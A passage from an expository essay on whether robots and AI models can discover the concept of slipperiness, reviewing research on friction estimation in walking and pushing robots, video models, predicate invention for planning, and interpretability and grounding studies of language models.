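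Cassie's movements didn't reveal everything in the true extrinsics, and a policy that expected perfect values walked noticeably worse with estimated ones. The researchers fixed this by retraining the policy on the imperfect estimates. In a second simulator, the robot then kept its balance on ground with a friction coefficient of 0.2, below the training minimum of 0.3, while two controllers that did not estimate extrinsics fell. The real robot also walked across a wet plastic sheet. The robot had evidently learned something that extends a little beyond its training, at least along the dimension people had chosen.

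### Robots without a friction reading

Evidence that a robot discovered slipperiness on its own would have to come from one that never receives the friction coefficient, even in training. Roboticists call facts that are available only in the simulator privileged information. In *SLR*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot without privileged information and report that it outperformed earlier methods.

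Their network turns recent movement into a latent vector, a list of numbers with no assigned meanings. Training makes vectors from neighbouring moments similar and pushes them away from those of randomly chosen other moments. Friction usually stays the same from one step to the next, so the training favours encoding it over things that change quickly, as in nonlinear ICA methods that look for slowly changing causes. But a heavy load or a weak motor also lasts from step to step. The training doesn't require any single number in the vector to represent friction, and walking well over difficult ground doesn't show that one does.

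*TAR* (Mousa, Karavis and colleagues, 2025) chooses its contrasting examples more carefully. It trains many simulated robots at once under different conditions, and pushes each robot's vector away from those of robots with different friction, terrain or loads. This encourages the network to represent whatever distinguishes one simulated world from another. Knowing which world a movement came from helps much as knowing the season helped the robot that had to separate slipperiness from brightness.

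During the main training, though, a "teacher" network receives the friction coefficient and guides the robot's own network. Mousa and colleagues designed the system so the robot can keep learning without the teacher once it leaves the simulator, but they found that privileged information improved performance by 20.3%. The contrasting robots can differ in terrain and load as well as friction, so the training doesn't require the network to separate friction from those other factors.

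The clearest recent result of this kind concerns softness. In *MILD* (2026), a two-legged robot stepped from a firm surface onto foam without warning. Its latent vectors formed distinct clusters on the two surfaces, and it lifted its feet higher on softer ground. Because the robot had never met such abrupt changes before, the paper concludes that it had learned about ground stiffness rather than memorised its training conditions. This is a reasonable argument for generalisation, but the training relied on an explicit model of how soft ground behaves, so people had again supplied the dimension of softness.

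Other work in 2026 follows the same pattern. *GM-Loco* (2026) trains a humanoid for loose, grainy ground by giving a teacher network the true material properties, while another network learns to infer the ground's stiffness from movement. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) contrasts methods that use unnamed latent context with methods that estimate named physical quantities, including one that estimates friction partly to assess safety. Engineers have good reason to want a number whose meaning they know, so they have limited incentive to make a walking robot discover friction on its own.

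### Learning friction by sliding objects

A robot arm can experiment more deliberately than a walking robot. *DensePhysNet* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that slides objects across a table and hits them with a rolling cylinder. A camera records the depth of the scene, and a network learns to predict how every pixel will move. The network receives no labels for friction or mass and learns only from the difference between its predictions and the movement that follows.

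The choice of action is important because different actions reveal different properties. If an object leaves the gripper at speed v and friction then slows it at a rate of µg, it travels a distance

d = v² / (2µg)

The mass has cancelled. At 1 metre per second, an object with a friction coefficient of 0.4 slides about 13 cm, and one with 0.7 slides about 7 cm, whatever they weigh. If the robot fixes the object's momentum p instead of its speed, then v = p/m and the distance becomes

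d = p² / (2µgm²)

Now doubling the mass has the same effect as quadrupling the friction, so a robot needs more than one kind of interaction to tell them apart. Slow pushing reveals little about either, because the object moves with the gripper and stops when the gripper does.

Xu and colleagues first tested the network on three simulated objects that looked identical but had the properties of plastic, wood and metal. The wood had higher friction than the other two, and the metal was heavier. They trained a simple classifier to name the material from the network's internal activity. The classifier was right 34% of the time when it used only the part that encodes a static image, compared with 33% for guessing. It was right 88% of the time when it used the part that builds up information over several interactions.

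When the network had learned only from sliding, it scored 69%. That is close to the 67% expected from a system that had learned only friction, which could recognise the wood every time but would have to guess between plastic and metal. On a real robot with three objects, the scores were 91% with both actions, 72% with sliding alone and 35% from appearance.

The researchers also trained a probe to read out the friction coefficient itself, choosing among 30 values between 0.4 and 0.7. They measured the probe's average error in steps of 0.01, weighting the error of each value by the probability the probe gave it. A probe that gives all 30 values equal probability has an error of about 10 steps.

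| Interactions | Friction error | Mass error |
|---|---|---|
| Slow pushes | 8.87 | 9.76 |
| Sliding | 4.07 | 9.23 |
| Collisions | 6.58 | 7.03 |
| Sliding and collisions | 3.81 | 4.24 |

An error of 3.81 steps is about 0.04 in the friction coefficient. The network had not seen the test objects' shapes in training. Its error started near the level of guessing and fell as the robot interacted with each object. The network had learned to estimate an object's friction from interaction, which is more useful than storing the friction of particular objects.

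Xu and colleagues' robot could also use what it found to slide an unfamiliar object to a target. It became more accurate after a few trial interactions, particularly with objects of unusual weight or friction, and it needed no friction labels to do this. In a different task, the robot had to launch a cube to knock an object to the right place, and it needed a probe trained on labelled examples to translate its internal activity into values that a physics program could use.

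DensePhysNet is better evidence of discovery than the oil trial, because its network learned to represent friction just by predicting motion. But people did much to arrange this, by choosing fast sliding because they knew it would reveal friction and, in the materials test, by making objects that differed in little else. It is also unclear whether the network has a separate variable for friction, because a simple probe could have recovered slipperiness just as well from the scrambled features u and v. Finding information with a probe doesn't show how a network uses it.

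### Trying before predicting

Later work gives robots more senses and larger models, but they still learn hidden properties by touching things. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) examines which properties a predictive model learns when a robot finger pushes objects that look the same but differ in mass, stiffness and drag. Drag is a force that slows an object in proportion to its speed. An object that starts at speed v coasts a distance of v divided by its drag rate, whatever its mass, so drag shows in the movement after contact. Stiffness shows in the peak force on the finger at impact, so a model with only vision would have much less chance of learning about it.

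Designers can also leave room for hidden properties without listing them. *Learning Attentive Neural Processes for Planning with Pushing Actions* (2025) divides a robot's model of an object into observable properties and latent ones, such as the centre of mass. The researchers chose the number of latent values that gave the strongest model. This gives the learner less information than a friction coefficient would, but it still builds in the assumption that some unseen property stays the same from push to push.

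*IMPULSE* (Jin and Chou, 2026) measured how much a few test pushes improve a prediction, using V-JEPA 2, a network that learns from video by predicting its own internal features, rather than pixels, for hidden or future parts of a clip. The simulated T-shaped blocks looked alike but differed in how easily they rotated, how much they bounced and how much friction they had with the pusher. Each block received the same push twice, once with no friction and once with a friction coefficient of 0.35. Without earlier experience, a predictor has to give the same answer for both.

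The system made three test pushes on each block and summarised the results in eight numbers. Using these numbers reduced the error in predicting V-JEPA 2's features one second ahead by 11.6% to 12.8% on 512 new blocks. The average error in the predicted position fell from 27.5 pixels to 14.2. Predictions did not improve at the moment of contact, before friction had time to matter, but the improvement grew afterwards. A single test push reduced the feature error by about 8%.

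Jin and Chou calculated the eight numbers with a formula for contact that matched the simulator, including its friction coefficient, so the predictor did not discover them itself. But they also ran a version that used the raw measurements of the pushes instead, and it did about as well, with reductions of 12.5% and 13.0%. So the pushes improved the predictions even when nobody had turned the results into an estimate of friction.

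The comparison measured only predictions, which a network could make without keeping friction separate from bounce. The pushes were also less informative than the true physical values, which reduced the predictor's error by 22.9%, about twice as much as three pushes did. Even five pushes reduced it by less.

### Seeing friction in video

A video model can observe how quickly things slow down, though it can't push them. Zhan and colleagues tested whether existing models detect this, along with the bounciness of balls and the thickness of liquids. For each property, they made 10,000 simulated training videos and three test sets. The first has 1,000 videos like those in training. The second has another 1,000, with different camera positions and, for friction, objects that start faster and from different places. The third has 100 real videos.

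They tested V-JEPA 2 and DynamiCrafter, a model that generates video. They froze both models, so training could not change their existing connections, and trained a small readout on top. The readout learns which parts of the model's internal activity to attend to and converts them into a friction coefficient. They also tested general-purpose language models that accept video, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by asking them questions.

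To check that friction could be determined from what was visible, the researchers calculated it directly from each object's path. They used the object's corners to reconstruct a view from above, then fitted a curve to its position over time. If α is the size of the coefficient of time squared, the object slows at a rate of 2α, so its friction coefficient is 2α/g.

The table gives the friction results. For estimates of a single video's friction, the score is the correlation with the true value, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. For comparisons, the model is given two videos and estimates the probability that the first has more friction. A score of 1 means these estimates perfectly separate the pairs where the first video has more friction from the other pairs, and 0.5 is chance.

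| System | Estimate: like training | Estimate: altered | Estimate: real | Comparison: like training | Comparison: altered | Comparison: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| DynamiCrafter | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Max | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
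| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

V-JEPA 2's correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.56 when the camera and starting conditions change, and to 0.21 on real videos. Its comparisons of real videos are no better than chance for friction, although they scored 0.99 for both balls and liquids. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the readout relied on the grid lines of the simulated floor, which make speed easy to judge and don't exist on a real table. Friction is also harder to estimate than the other two properties, because a model has to track a change of speed while allowing for perspective. The training range can't have helped either, since the simulated coefficients ran from 0 to 0.2 and the real ones from 0.105 to 0.544.

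The researchers then trained the readout further on real videos. V-JEPA 2's correlation rose to 0.73 and its comparison score to 0.87, while DynamiCrafter's correlation rose to 0.80. V-JEPA 2 itself stayed frozen, so the information behind its better estimates must already have been in its features, and the original readout had learned to extract it in a way that worked only in the simulator.

That information may not have been about motion. The extra training videos showed different objects and surfaces from the test videos, so the readout could not have relied on remembering each pair. But the training surfaces included a red towel and the test surfaces included a grey one, and a Lego brick on the grey towel had the highest friction of any pair. A readout that learned "towels are grippy" would have gained some accuracy without using the object's deceleration. With only two objects and three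 surfaces in the real test, a few such shortcuts could have raised accuracy a lot.

### Recognising a material or inferring a property

Gemini's results show the same problem more clearly. It scored a near-perfect 0.97 when comparing real videos, but only 0.56 and 0.52 on the simulated sets. The researchers had even told the language models which visual cue to focus on for the comparisons. If Gemini had been measuring how fast the objects slowed down, it should have done well on at least some of the simulated videos, where the direct calculation was almost perfect.

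Zhan and colleagues think the language models tend to recognise the object and the surface and rely on what they have learned about such materials. This doesn't help in the simulated videos, where appearance varies independently of friction. In the real videos, a model that has learned that towels are rough can do well without following the motion.

The results for liquids fit this explanation. Gemini scored 0.95 on real comparisons, where it might recognise maple syrup, and 0.48 and 0.69 on simulated ones. The results for balls fit less well. Gemini scored 0.80 on one simulated set, so it can sometimes use simulated motion, but only 0.47 on real videos, although it could presumably tell a tennis ball from a tomato. The explanation also doesn't account for why Gemini ranks real surfaces by friction so well, yet its individual estimates have a correlation of only 0.12. One possible reason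 is that the example videos in its prompt for the estimation task came from the simulator, where friction values are much lower.

Unfamiliar graphics may explain part of the gap between real and simulated videos. Showing Gemini a single still frame from each real video would directly test whether it relies on deceleration. If it compared the stills almost as well as the videos, it could hardly be doing so.

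These language models are also old by the field's standards. No one appears to have published a repeat of the friction test with models from 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The confound would remain no matter how well a newer model scored on the real videos.

Recognising a material gives the typical friction of that kind of surface before anyone steps on it. Most of that knowledge comes from other people's experience. Inference from motion gives the friction of this particular surface today, but only after something has slid on it. A dry tile and a tile with a thin film of clear soap may look the same on video, so recognition would give both the same friction, while a sliding box would reveal the difference at once. It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and see a difference in friction where there is none, as the New York students did when they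 judged boards by their shine.

Most of the systems in this section can link slipperiness to either motion or appearance, but not both. The A1 can estimate friction after it slips, but it has no camera, so it can't connect the slip to the look of the floor. DensePhysNet receives depth data but no colour, so it can't learn that a certain sheen often goes with a long slide. Gemini can apparently recognise a towel as grippy, but it showed little sign of detecting how quickly an object stops.

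A person who slips on a tile steps more carefully on the next tile of that kind, but changes their mind if it turns out to be dry. A fair test of whether a machine can do the same would use a surface that looks grippy but lets things slide. Someone could wet Zhan's grey towel, freeze it flat and film the Lego brick sliding across it. A model that had only learned about towels would still rate it as grippy, while one that had learned to detect friction from motion would rate it as slippery because the brick kept sliding.

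## Can a robot invent a new category and plan with it?

The walking and pushing robots adjusted to friction through continuous numbers inside their networks. A robot that plans several actions ahead also has to work out what each action requires and what it changes. Most planning programs do this with predicates, which are yes-or-no categories such as On(box, table). If a planner's predicates don't distinguish a case where an action worked from one where it failed, the planner will keep making the same mistake. Predicate invention means adding a predicate that separates the two cases.

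### Two pushes that look the same

Suppose a robot has a skill called Push, which shoves a box towards the far side of a table. The planner describes the skill with what it requires and what it achieves:

- Requires: On(box, table) and HandEmpty(robot)
- Result: AtFarSide(box, table)

The box leaves the robot's hand at 1 metre per second, with 30 cm of table ahead of it. On an oak table with a coefficient of friction of 0.4, a cardboard box stops after 13 cm. On a polished table with a coefficient of 0.1, it would need 51 cm to stop, so it falls off the edge. Both pushes began with the box on the table and the robot's hand empty, so no rule that uses only these predicates can predict that one push will succeed and the other will fail.

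The system therefore adds Slippery(box, table), which is false for the first push and true for the second. The push now has a third requirement:

- Requires: On(box, table), HandEmpty(robot) and not Slippery(box, table)
- Result: AtFarSide(box, table)

If the robot needs the box on the far side of the polished table, the planner will look for another way to get it there, such as carrying it.

The predicate needs two objects because friction depends on both surfaces. With Slippery(box), the robot would mark the cardboard box as slippery after the fall and then avoid pushing it across the oak table, where pushing works. Slippery(table) would be wrong for a box with rubber feet, which stops safely on the polished table.

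A yes-or-no category also loses information. For this push, the dividing line between slippery and not slippery is a coefficient of 0.17, at which the box slides 30 cm. At half the speed, the line would be about 0.04. A robot that practised only one kind of push would have a category closer to "too slippery for this push" than to slipperiness in general.

### Why a new category has to earn its place

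Predicate invention comes from inductive logic programming, the study of how programs can learn logical rules from examples. In 1988 Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine described CIGOL, a program that invented predicates not found in its examples when doing so simplified its rules. It then asked a human teacher to name them.

Without a preference like this, the robot could separate the two pushes by a coincidence, such as which table was nearer the window. Extra predicates also make planning harder. With three boxes and two tables, Slippery(box, table) can be true or false of six pairs, which multiplies the number of situations the planner can represent by 2⁶, or 64. Modern systems therefore keep a new predicate only if it improves their predictions or plans, though they measure improvement in different ways.

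### How SkillWrapper invents a predicate

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with no predicates. Its robot has ready-made skills, such as picking up, stacking and cutting, and can detect whether each attempt succeeds, but it doesn't know what any skill requires or changes.

The robot first tries out sequences of skills that a foundation model suggests. The system favours sequences that it expects to include both successes and failures, and that contain pairs of consecutive skills it has rarely tried. It then looks for two attempts at the same skill, one successful and one not, that meet either of two conditions:

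- The current model predicts that both attempts will succeed.
- Both attempts produce the same change, as far as the existing predicates can describe it.

The two pushes meet the first condition. They would meet the second if the robot's only relevant predicate were NearRobot(box), which becomes false whether the box stops at the far side or lands on the floor. The robot would then need a predicate for where the box ended up. Yang and colleagues found that the first condition led to most of the invented predicates. The second mattered for actions that no later action depends on, such as spreading peanut butter.

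The foundation model, GPT-5 in these experiments, receives a contrasting pair and proposes a predicate, described in words, that might explain the difference. The same model then uses images from all the robot's attempts to judge whether the predicate holds in each.

The system then scores the new predicate. It works out what each skill would require if the predicate were added, and calculates the share of past attempts that the revised model correctly classifies as successes or failures. It keeps the predicate if that share exceeds a threshold.

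Say the robot has made 12 pushes and 8 succeeded. The old model predicts success every time, so it is correct for 8 of the 12, or 67%. If the foundation model labels three of the four failures as slippery and none of the successes, the new model is correct for 11, or 92%, which would pass a threshold of 90%.

Mistakes about successful pushes do more damage. The system requires a condition only if it was true before every successful attempt with the same effect. If the foundation model labels even one successful push as slippery, the system drops the "not Slippery" requirement and the score falls back to 67%.

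This strictness can protect the robot from a spurious correlation. If the foundation model proposes "the table is shiny", a single successful push on a shiny table with good grip rules it out. But if every shiny table the robot tries is slippery and no dull one is, "shiny" will pass.

Even if the predicate is called "slippery", the foundation model still has to judge from a picture whether a surface is slippery. If the model relies on shine, as the New York undergraduates did, it will label the shiny table with good grip as slippery, and the system will reject the right predicate because of that mistake. And if a film of clear soap doesn't show in the picture, no choice of predicate will help the model detect it.

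The system can use an accepted predicate to describe any of the robot's skills. Dragging a heavy crate, for example, might succeed only when Slippery(crate, floor) is true, so the same category would be a reason against pushing and for dragging.

### How well the invented predicates work

Yang and colleagues tested SkillWrapper in a simulated kitchen with six objects and five skills. They set 20 easy problems needing up to 7 steps, 20 hard ones needing up to 15, and 10 impossible ones that the planner should identify as such. The table gives the percentage of each type that the system handled correctly, averaged over five runs.

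| Method | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates and rules written by an expert | 81.0 | 58.1 | 100 |
| The simulator's own predicates | 79.0 | 22.0 | 42.0 |
| SkillWrapper | 74.0 | 40.0 | 100 |
| SkillWrapper without its preferences among suggested sequences | 76.0 | 24.0 | 80.0 |
| SkillWrapper with random trials | 4.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Foundation model invents predicates in batches | 23.3 | 1.7 | 63.3 |
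| Foundation model plans directly from images | 46.0 | 13.9 | 20.0 |

The simulator's designers wrote eight predicates to cover every possible state of the kitchen, but none recorded whether anything was on top of an object, so the planner kept trying to pull ingredients from the bottom of a stack. SkillWrapper invented a predicate for a clear top surface. This is probably the best example here of a robot's failures revealing a category the designers had overlooked.

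The version that used random trials had few successes to compare with its failures, so it learned too little to plan for almost any problem. It scored perfectly on impossible problems only because it rarely found a plan for any problem. The version that invented predicates in batches used the same foundation model and collected data in the same way, but it didn't wait for a contrasting pair or score its proposals. It invented too many predicates, and the planner treated accidental details as requirements.

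SkillWrapper sometimes made this mistake too. In the kitchen it invented a predicate for being on a cutting board, which split the robot's attempts into groups too small to show which details mattered. The same could happen with slipperiness if the system split it into "waxed", "oily" and "wet" after only a few pushes of each kind.

SkillWrapper learned predicates on a real robot arm in three small settings and was then tested on further problems in the same settings. It solved about 77% of these, compared with 67% for the expert's predicates. The team suggests that the foundation model may recognise categories it defined itself more reliably than ones an expert wrote. But there were only five problems and three runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

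The predicates include "gripper empty", "plate is dirty" and "stacked on". Many of their definitions mention what is visible. None is a hidden physical property like friction, so the experiments show that the method can find useful categories but not that it could find Slippery.

### Learning a predicate from what actions change

SkillWrapper is a top-down method, in which a foundation model supplies the idea for a category. Bottom-up methods instead find categories by fitting them to the robot's data. One of these, IVNTR (2025), looks for categories that start or stop applying in a consistent pattern as the robot acts.

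A pattern records whether each action makes the predicate true (+1), makes it false (−1) or leaves it unchanged (0). For a robot that can pick up a toy, put it down and push a storage box, the pattern (+1, −1, 0) describes holding a toy. IVNTR trains a neural network so that its output follows this pattern, without anyone labelling the states in which the robot is holding something.

If the pattern is wrong, the network can't fit the data. Under (+1, 0, 0), picking up a toy makes the predicate true and putting it down leaves it true, so the next pick-up can't change it from false to true as the pattern requires. When the network's error is high, IVNTR tries another pattern. But a robot with ten actions has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible patterns, so the search is slow.

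*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes UniPred, a system that combines the two approaches. A language model proposes predicates and their patterns, a neural network tries to learn each one from demonstrations, and the network's error guides the language model's next proposals. UniPred then adds the successful candidates one at a time, as long as they help the planner reproduce the demonstrated plans with less searching.

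Wang and colleagues tested UniPred in five simulated domains and two real ones. They report that it learned three to four times as fast as bottom-up methods and had two to four times the success rate of top-down ones. The comparison with IVNTR is clearest in three of the simulations, where the test problems had arrangements or numbers of objects that the robot hadn't seen in training.

| Domain | UniPred success | IVNTR success | UniPred learning time | IVNTR learning time |
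|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 95.2% | 94.0% | 20 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Blocks | 81.6% | 73.2% | 68 minutes | 216 minutes |
| Tools | 100% | 100% | 196 minutes | 753 minutes |

IVNTR solved no problems in a fourth simulation, in which a robot had to clear toys from a table before wiping it, because IVNTR couldn't properly handle a condition about all the toys at once, such as "no toy is on the table". With UniPred's way of handling such conditions, IVNTR solved 91.6% of the test problems, compared with 93.4% for UniPred. On unfamiliar tasks from real photographs, the improved IVNTR succeeded 90% of the time at table cleaning and 96% at retrieving objects from clutter, compared with 92% and 98% for UniPred. Language-model proposals made the search much faster but had little effect on how good the final plans were.

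The top-down comparison is harder to interpret. The main rival, Pix2Pred, uses a foundation model both to propose predicates and to judge from images whether they are true. It didn't produce a usable set for the real tasks, so the researchers gave it the correct predicates. Even then, it succeeded on only 33% of unfamiliar table-cleaning tasks and 18% of retrieval tasks. When they also supplied some of the correct judgements, these figures rose to 73% and 87%. Much of UniPred's advantage therefore came from recognising when a predicate was true, which would be even more important for judging slipperiness than for judging whether toys are in a box.

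### Why UniPred would not invent Slippery

UniPred and IVNTR invent only predicates whose truth can change during a task. People must supply fixed properties, such as an object's colour or size. If no action changes the friction between a box and a table, Slippery(box, table) is a fixed property too.

The training method makes this restriction hard to avoid. The pattern for a fixed property is 0 for every action, so the network only has to give the same output before and after each one. It can do this perfectly by always outputting "no", so nothing in the training would lead it to learn which tables are slippery.

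A robot that could also spill water and mop it up would have more to learn from. Slippery would have +1 for spilling, −1 for mopping and 0 for pushing. But "wet" has the same pattern, so the network might learn to recognise water and still miss a waxed table, which stays slippery after mopping.

### When the world keeps moving

A box keeps sliding after the robot lets go, so its fall is caused partly by the robot and partly by a process that continues on its own. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for learning about such processes, which also include a kettle coming to the boil and dominoes falling one after another.

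ExoPredicator describes each process by the conditions that start it, any conditions that must continue to hold, its effect, how reliably the effect follows, and how long it takes. For the box on the polished table, the starting conditions would be that the box is moving and Slippery(box, table) is true. The effect would be that the box leaves the table about 0.4 seconds later. With that model, the planner could predict that the box would fall before the robot could walk round and catch it.

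The system starts with some predicates about the robot, such as whether it is holding something. A foundation model proposes more predicates from one or two demonstrations and writes each as a short program. A search then adds these one at a time, favouring models that explain the robot's experience with few predicates.

The prompt limits which predicates the foundation model can propose. The model must not propose predicates based purely on position or angle. It may propose predicates about distance, alignment or what an object can do, such as those with names that begin with "Can" or "AbleTo", only if the data already record those relations directly. It must not build a predicate by combining others with "and", "or" or "not". If a quantity such as the water level in a jug rises towards a goal, the model should propose a predicate only for the end point, not the stages before it.

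These rules give the system a strong inductive bias, and they limit how it could represent slipperiness. CanSlide(box, table) would break the rule about capabilities. Slippery(box, table) might be acceptable, but the program has to compute it from the listed features of the objects. Liang and colleagues assume those features are sufficient for any predicate the robot needs, so in practice somebody would have to put friction, or a good substitute for it, on the list.

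The predicate closest to a hidden physical property was IsImmovable, which the system invented for a puzzle with dominoes. Some dominoes were too heavy for the others to knock over, and the planner had to identify a goal involving them as impossible. The heavy dominoes were also red, so a predicate based on colour would have worked just as well.

Liang and colleagues tested the system in five simulated domains, with 50 new problems in each. Without any learning, it solved almost none of them. After at most three rounds of practice, it solved nearly all of the problems in three domains and more than 80% in the other two. It matched or beat hand-written models in four of the five domains, probably because it learned the delays from data, while the researchers had set the delays in the hand-written models themselves.

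The system also needed the language model's help to find the conditions for each process. Without it, the number of possible sets of conditions sometimes reached 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. A version that relied only on the language model's judgement, without checking how well each set explained the data, did worse, especially where the world behaved in unusual ways.

In the kettle domain, water spills if there is no jug under the tap or if the jug is already full, but the system learned only the first cause. It assumes that each effect has a single process behind it, so it needs a more general predicate to cover both cases. For the same reason, a robot that learned that boxes slide off waxed tables could fail to learn that they also slide off dusty tables, unless it already had a predicate that included both.

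### Who came up with the category?

One could object that these robots don't invent much, because their foundation models learned from writing in which people had already distinguished clean plates from dirty ones. Yang and colleagues prove that SkillWrapper's errors shrink with experience, but their proof assumes that the foundation model can express every predicate the robot needs and judges them all correctly. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that human knowledge limits the predicates UniPred can find.

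The usual reply is that the robot keeps only the proposals that its own experience supports. The experiments support this limited point, because a language model's first guesses were not enough. In the kitchen, SkillWrapper solved 74% of the easy problems, while the same foundation model working in batches solved 23%. When UniPred's language model had only one chance to propose predicates, with no refinement from data, average success on test problems in four simulated domains fell from 94% to 25%.

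But choosing a category is different from forming one. If a robot slides off three tables and picks "slippery" from a list, its failures show that the word is useful there, but people long ago did most of the work of grouping ice, oil and dust. Experience influences the candidates even less in ExoPredicator, which generates them all from the first demonstrations and only selects among them afterwards. SkillWrapper does better, since it proposes each candidate in response to a particular failure.

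The strongest evidence against the objection comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues removed the names of actions and known predicates from UniPred's prompt. The language model still had the types of objects and a brief description of the task, but it could no longer infer much from a name like "PickToyFromTable". Success on test problems fell only from 92.3% to 91.9%, though learning took more than three times as long. IVNTR, which has no language model to suggest predicates, reached 89.1% and took slightly longer than UniPred did without the names. So a system can find useful categories without taking them from language, at least when people have supplied the actions, the demonstrations and any fixed properties that matter.

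None of these methods fully covers Slippery. UniPred and IVNTR depend less on human words, but they rely on people to supply fixed properties. SkillWrapper could add a fixed property, but it depends on a foundation model to propose it and recognize it in an image. All three systems also evaluate a predicate from the state of the world at a single moment, while friction can be observed only over time. A robot could instead nudge the box a centimetre, watch whether it kept moving, and use the result to decide whether Slippery(box, table) was true before attempting the full push.

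## Did the system form the concept or inherit it from people?

SkillWrapper's foundation model got "plate is dirty" from human writing, and a language model can get "slippery" the same way. In its training text, people describe ice, soap and eels as slippery, and also arguments and politicians. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and trained on no human games, so any concept it has must come from its own play or from the way people set it up.

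### Looking for concepts inside a language model

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. A single number rarely stands for anything recognisable, because the model spreads most concepts over many of them. One popular tool for separating the concepts is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rebuilds the activations from a large stock of candidate features while using as few as it can. If x is the list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths of the features, training minimises

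‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first part is the error, the second discourages the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. With λ = 0.1, a version with an error of 0.2 and a total strength of 10 scores 0.2 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.2. One with an error of 0.5 and a total strength of 3 scores 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. Lower scores are better, so training would favor the second version, which is less accurate but simpler. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strongest and try to work out what it represents. A feature that was strong for black ice, spilled oil and wet soap but weak for carpet might represent slipperiness. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) applied this tool to Google's Gemma models and reports evidence of features related to the senses and movement.

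A feature looks more like a concept if it doesn't depend on particular words. *J-Space* (2026), a blog article, describes how Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced multilingual circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features handled smallness and oppositeness each time, while others determined the language of the answer.

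Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a tool that starts from words, so nobody has to guess what a feature means. Their "Jacobian lens" calculates how a tiny change to the activations in a middle layer would affect the model's chance of producing each word, either immediately or later. In any one passage, this effect depends partly on the topic, so they average it over a thousand passages. The averages form a matrix J for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens computes

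word scores = U J h

where h is the list of activations and U is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activations into words. The highest-scoring words are the ones these activations generally make the model more likely to say.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens often picked out ideas that appeared in neither the input nor the answer. While the model counted to five, for example, "halfway" and "done" scored highly although it wrote neither. The lens also showed the model recognising a face in an image, a bug in some code, and the biological function of a protein from its raw sequence. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning, so the representations contribute to that reasoning.

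The lens can show a model applying an old concept to unfamiliar material, but it is poorly suited to discovering that the model has formed a new one. It would be easy to check, for example, whether "slippery" scores high for both a photograph of a wet tile and a German warning about black ice. But the basic lens covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and the researchers' extensions to longer phrases still rely on words, so a category that no person had ever named would be very hard to find this way.

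### What text leaves out

People learn about slipperiness partly through their hands and feet, and text may convey that part badly. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and language models rate about 4,400 English words.

The human ratings came from two existing surveys. In one, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture they were. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experienced each thing through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body, including the foot and leg. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro almost the same instructions, but changed "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience" because the models kept replying that they had no body.

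The researchers measured how closely pairs of people agreed and how closely each model agreed with individual people. In the table, a result is human-level if the model's agreement with people was not detectably lower than people's agreement with one another.

| Type of rating | Human-level results, all four models | Human-level results, GPT-4 only |
|---|---|---|
| Not about a specific sense or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
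| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Touch and the foot matter most for slipperiness. On touch, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly better than people agreed with one another, while the other models fell short of human agreement by 1.25 to about 4 standard deviations. On the foot and leg, GPT-4 fell short by 0.18 standard deviations and the others by 1.1 to 2.3. Because the models differ so much, a poor score from one of them is weak evidence about the limits of learning from text. Human-level agreement is also a modest standard, because individual people differ a good deal in how they rate words.

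GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions most closely related to sight, including touch. How closely a dimension was related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in these improvements, and for 26% in the comparison between Gemini and PaLM. This fits the idea that pictures can partly make up for a missing sense of touch. However, the newer models probably differed from the older ones in many other ways.

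Those models date from 2023, but *The Grounding Gap* still found a large and consistent gap between people and 21 newer models when the models were asked for the properties of abstract concepts instead of ratings. It also cites earlier work in which models could approximate people's ratings of emotional and bodily associations. Ratings may be easier because the question supplies the feature. A model rating how strongly people experience "ice" through their feet doesn't have to bring up feet itself, as it would if asked what ice is like.

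*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a recent study in which models' ratings improved substantially after further training on some of the human answers. But in that case people have taught the models about bodily experience, which the models still haven't had.

The ratings suggest that a model's concept of slipperiness may lack some of the bodily associations that people have. They don't measure whether the model knows what will happen on a wet floor, and a model could underrate the connection between ice and feet and still give excellent advice about icy pavements. The A1 robot, by contrast, can respond to oil under its feet but has no way to connect this with fish, soap or a warning sign.

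### Does borrowing disqualify a concept?

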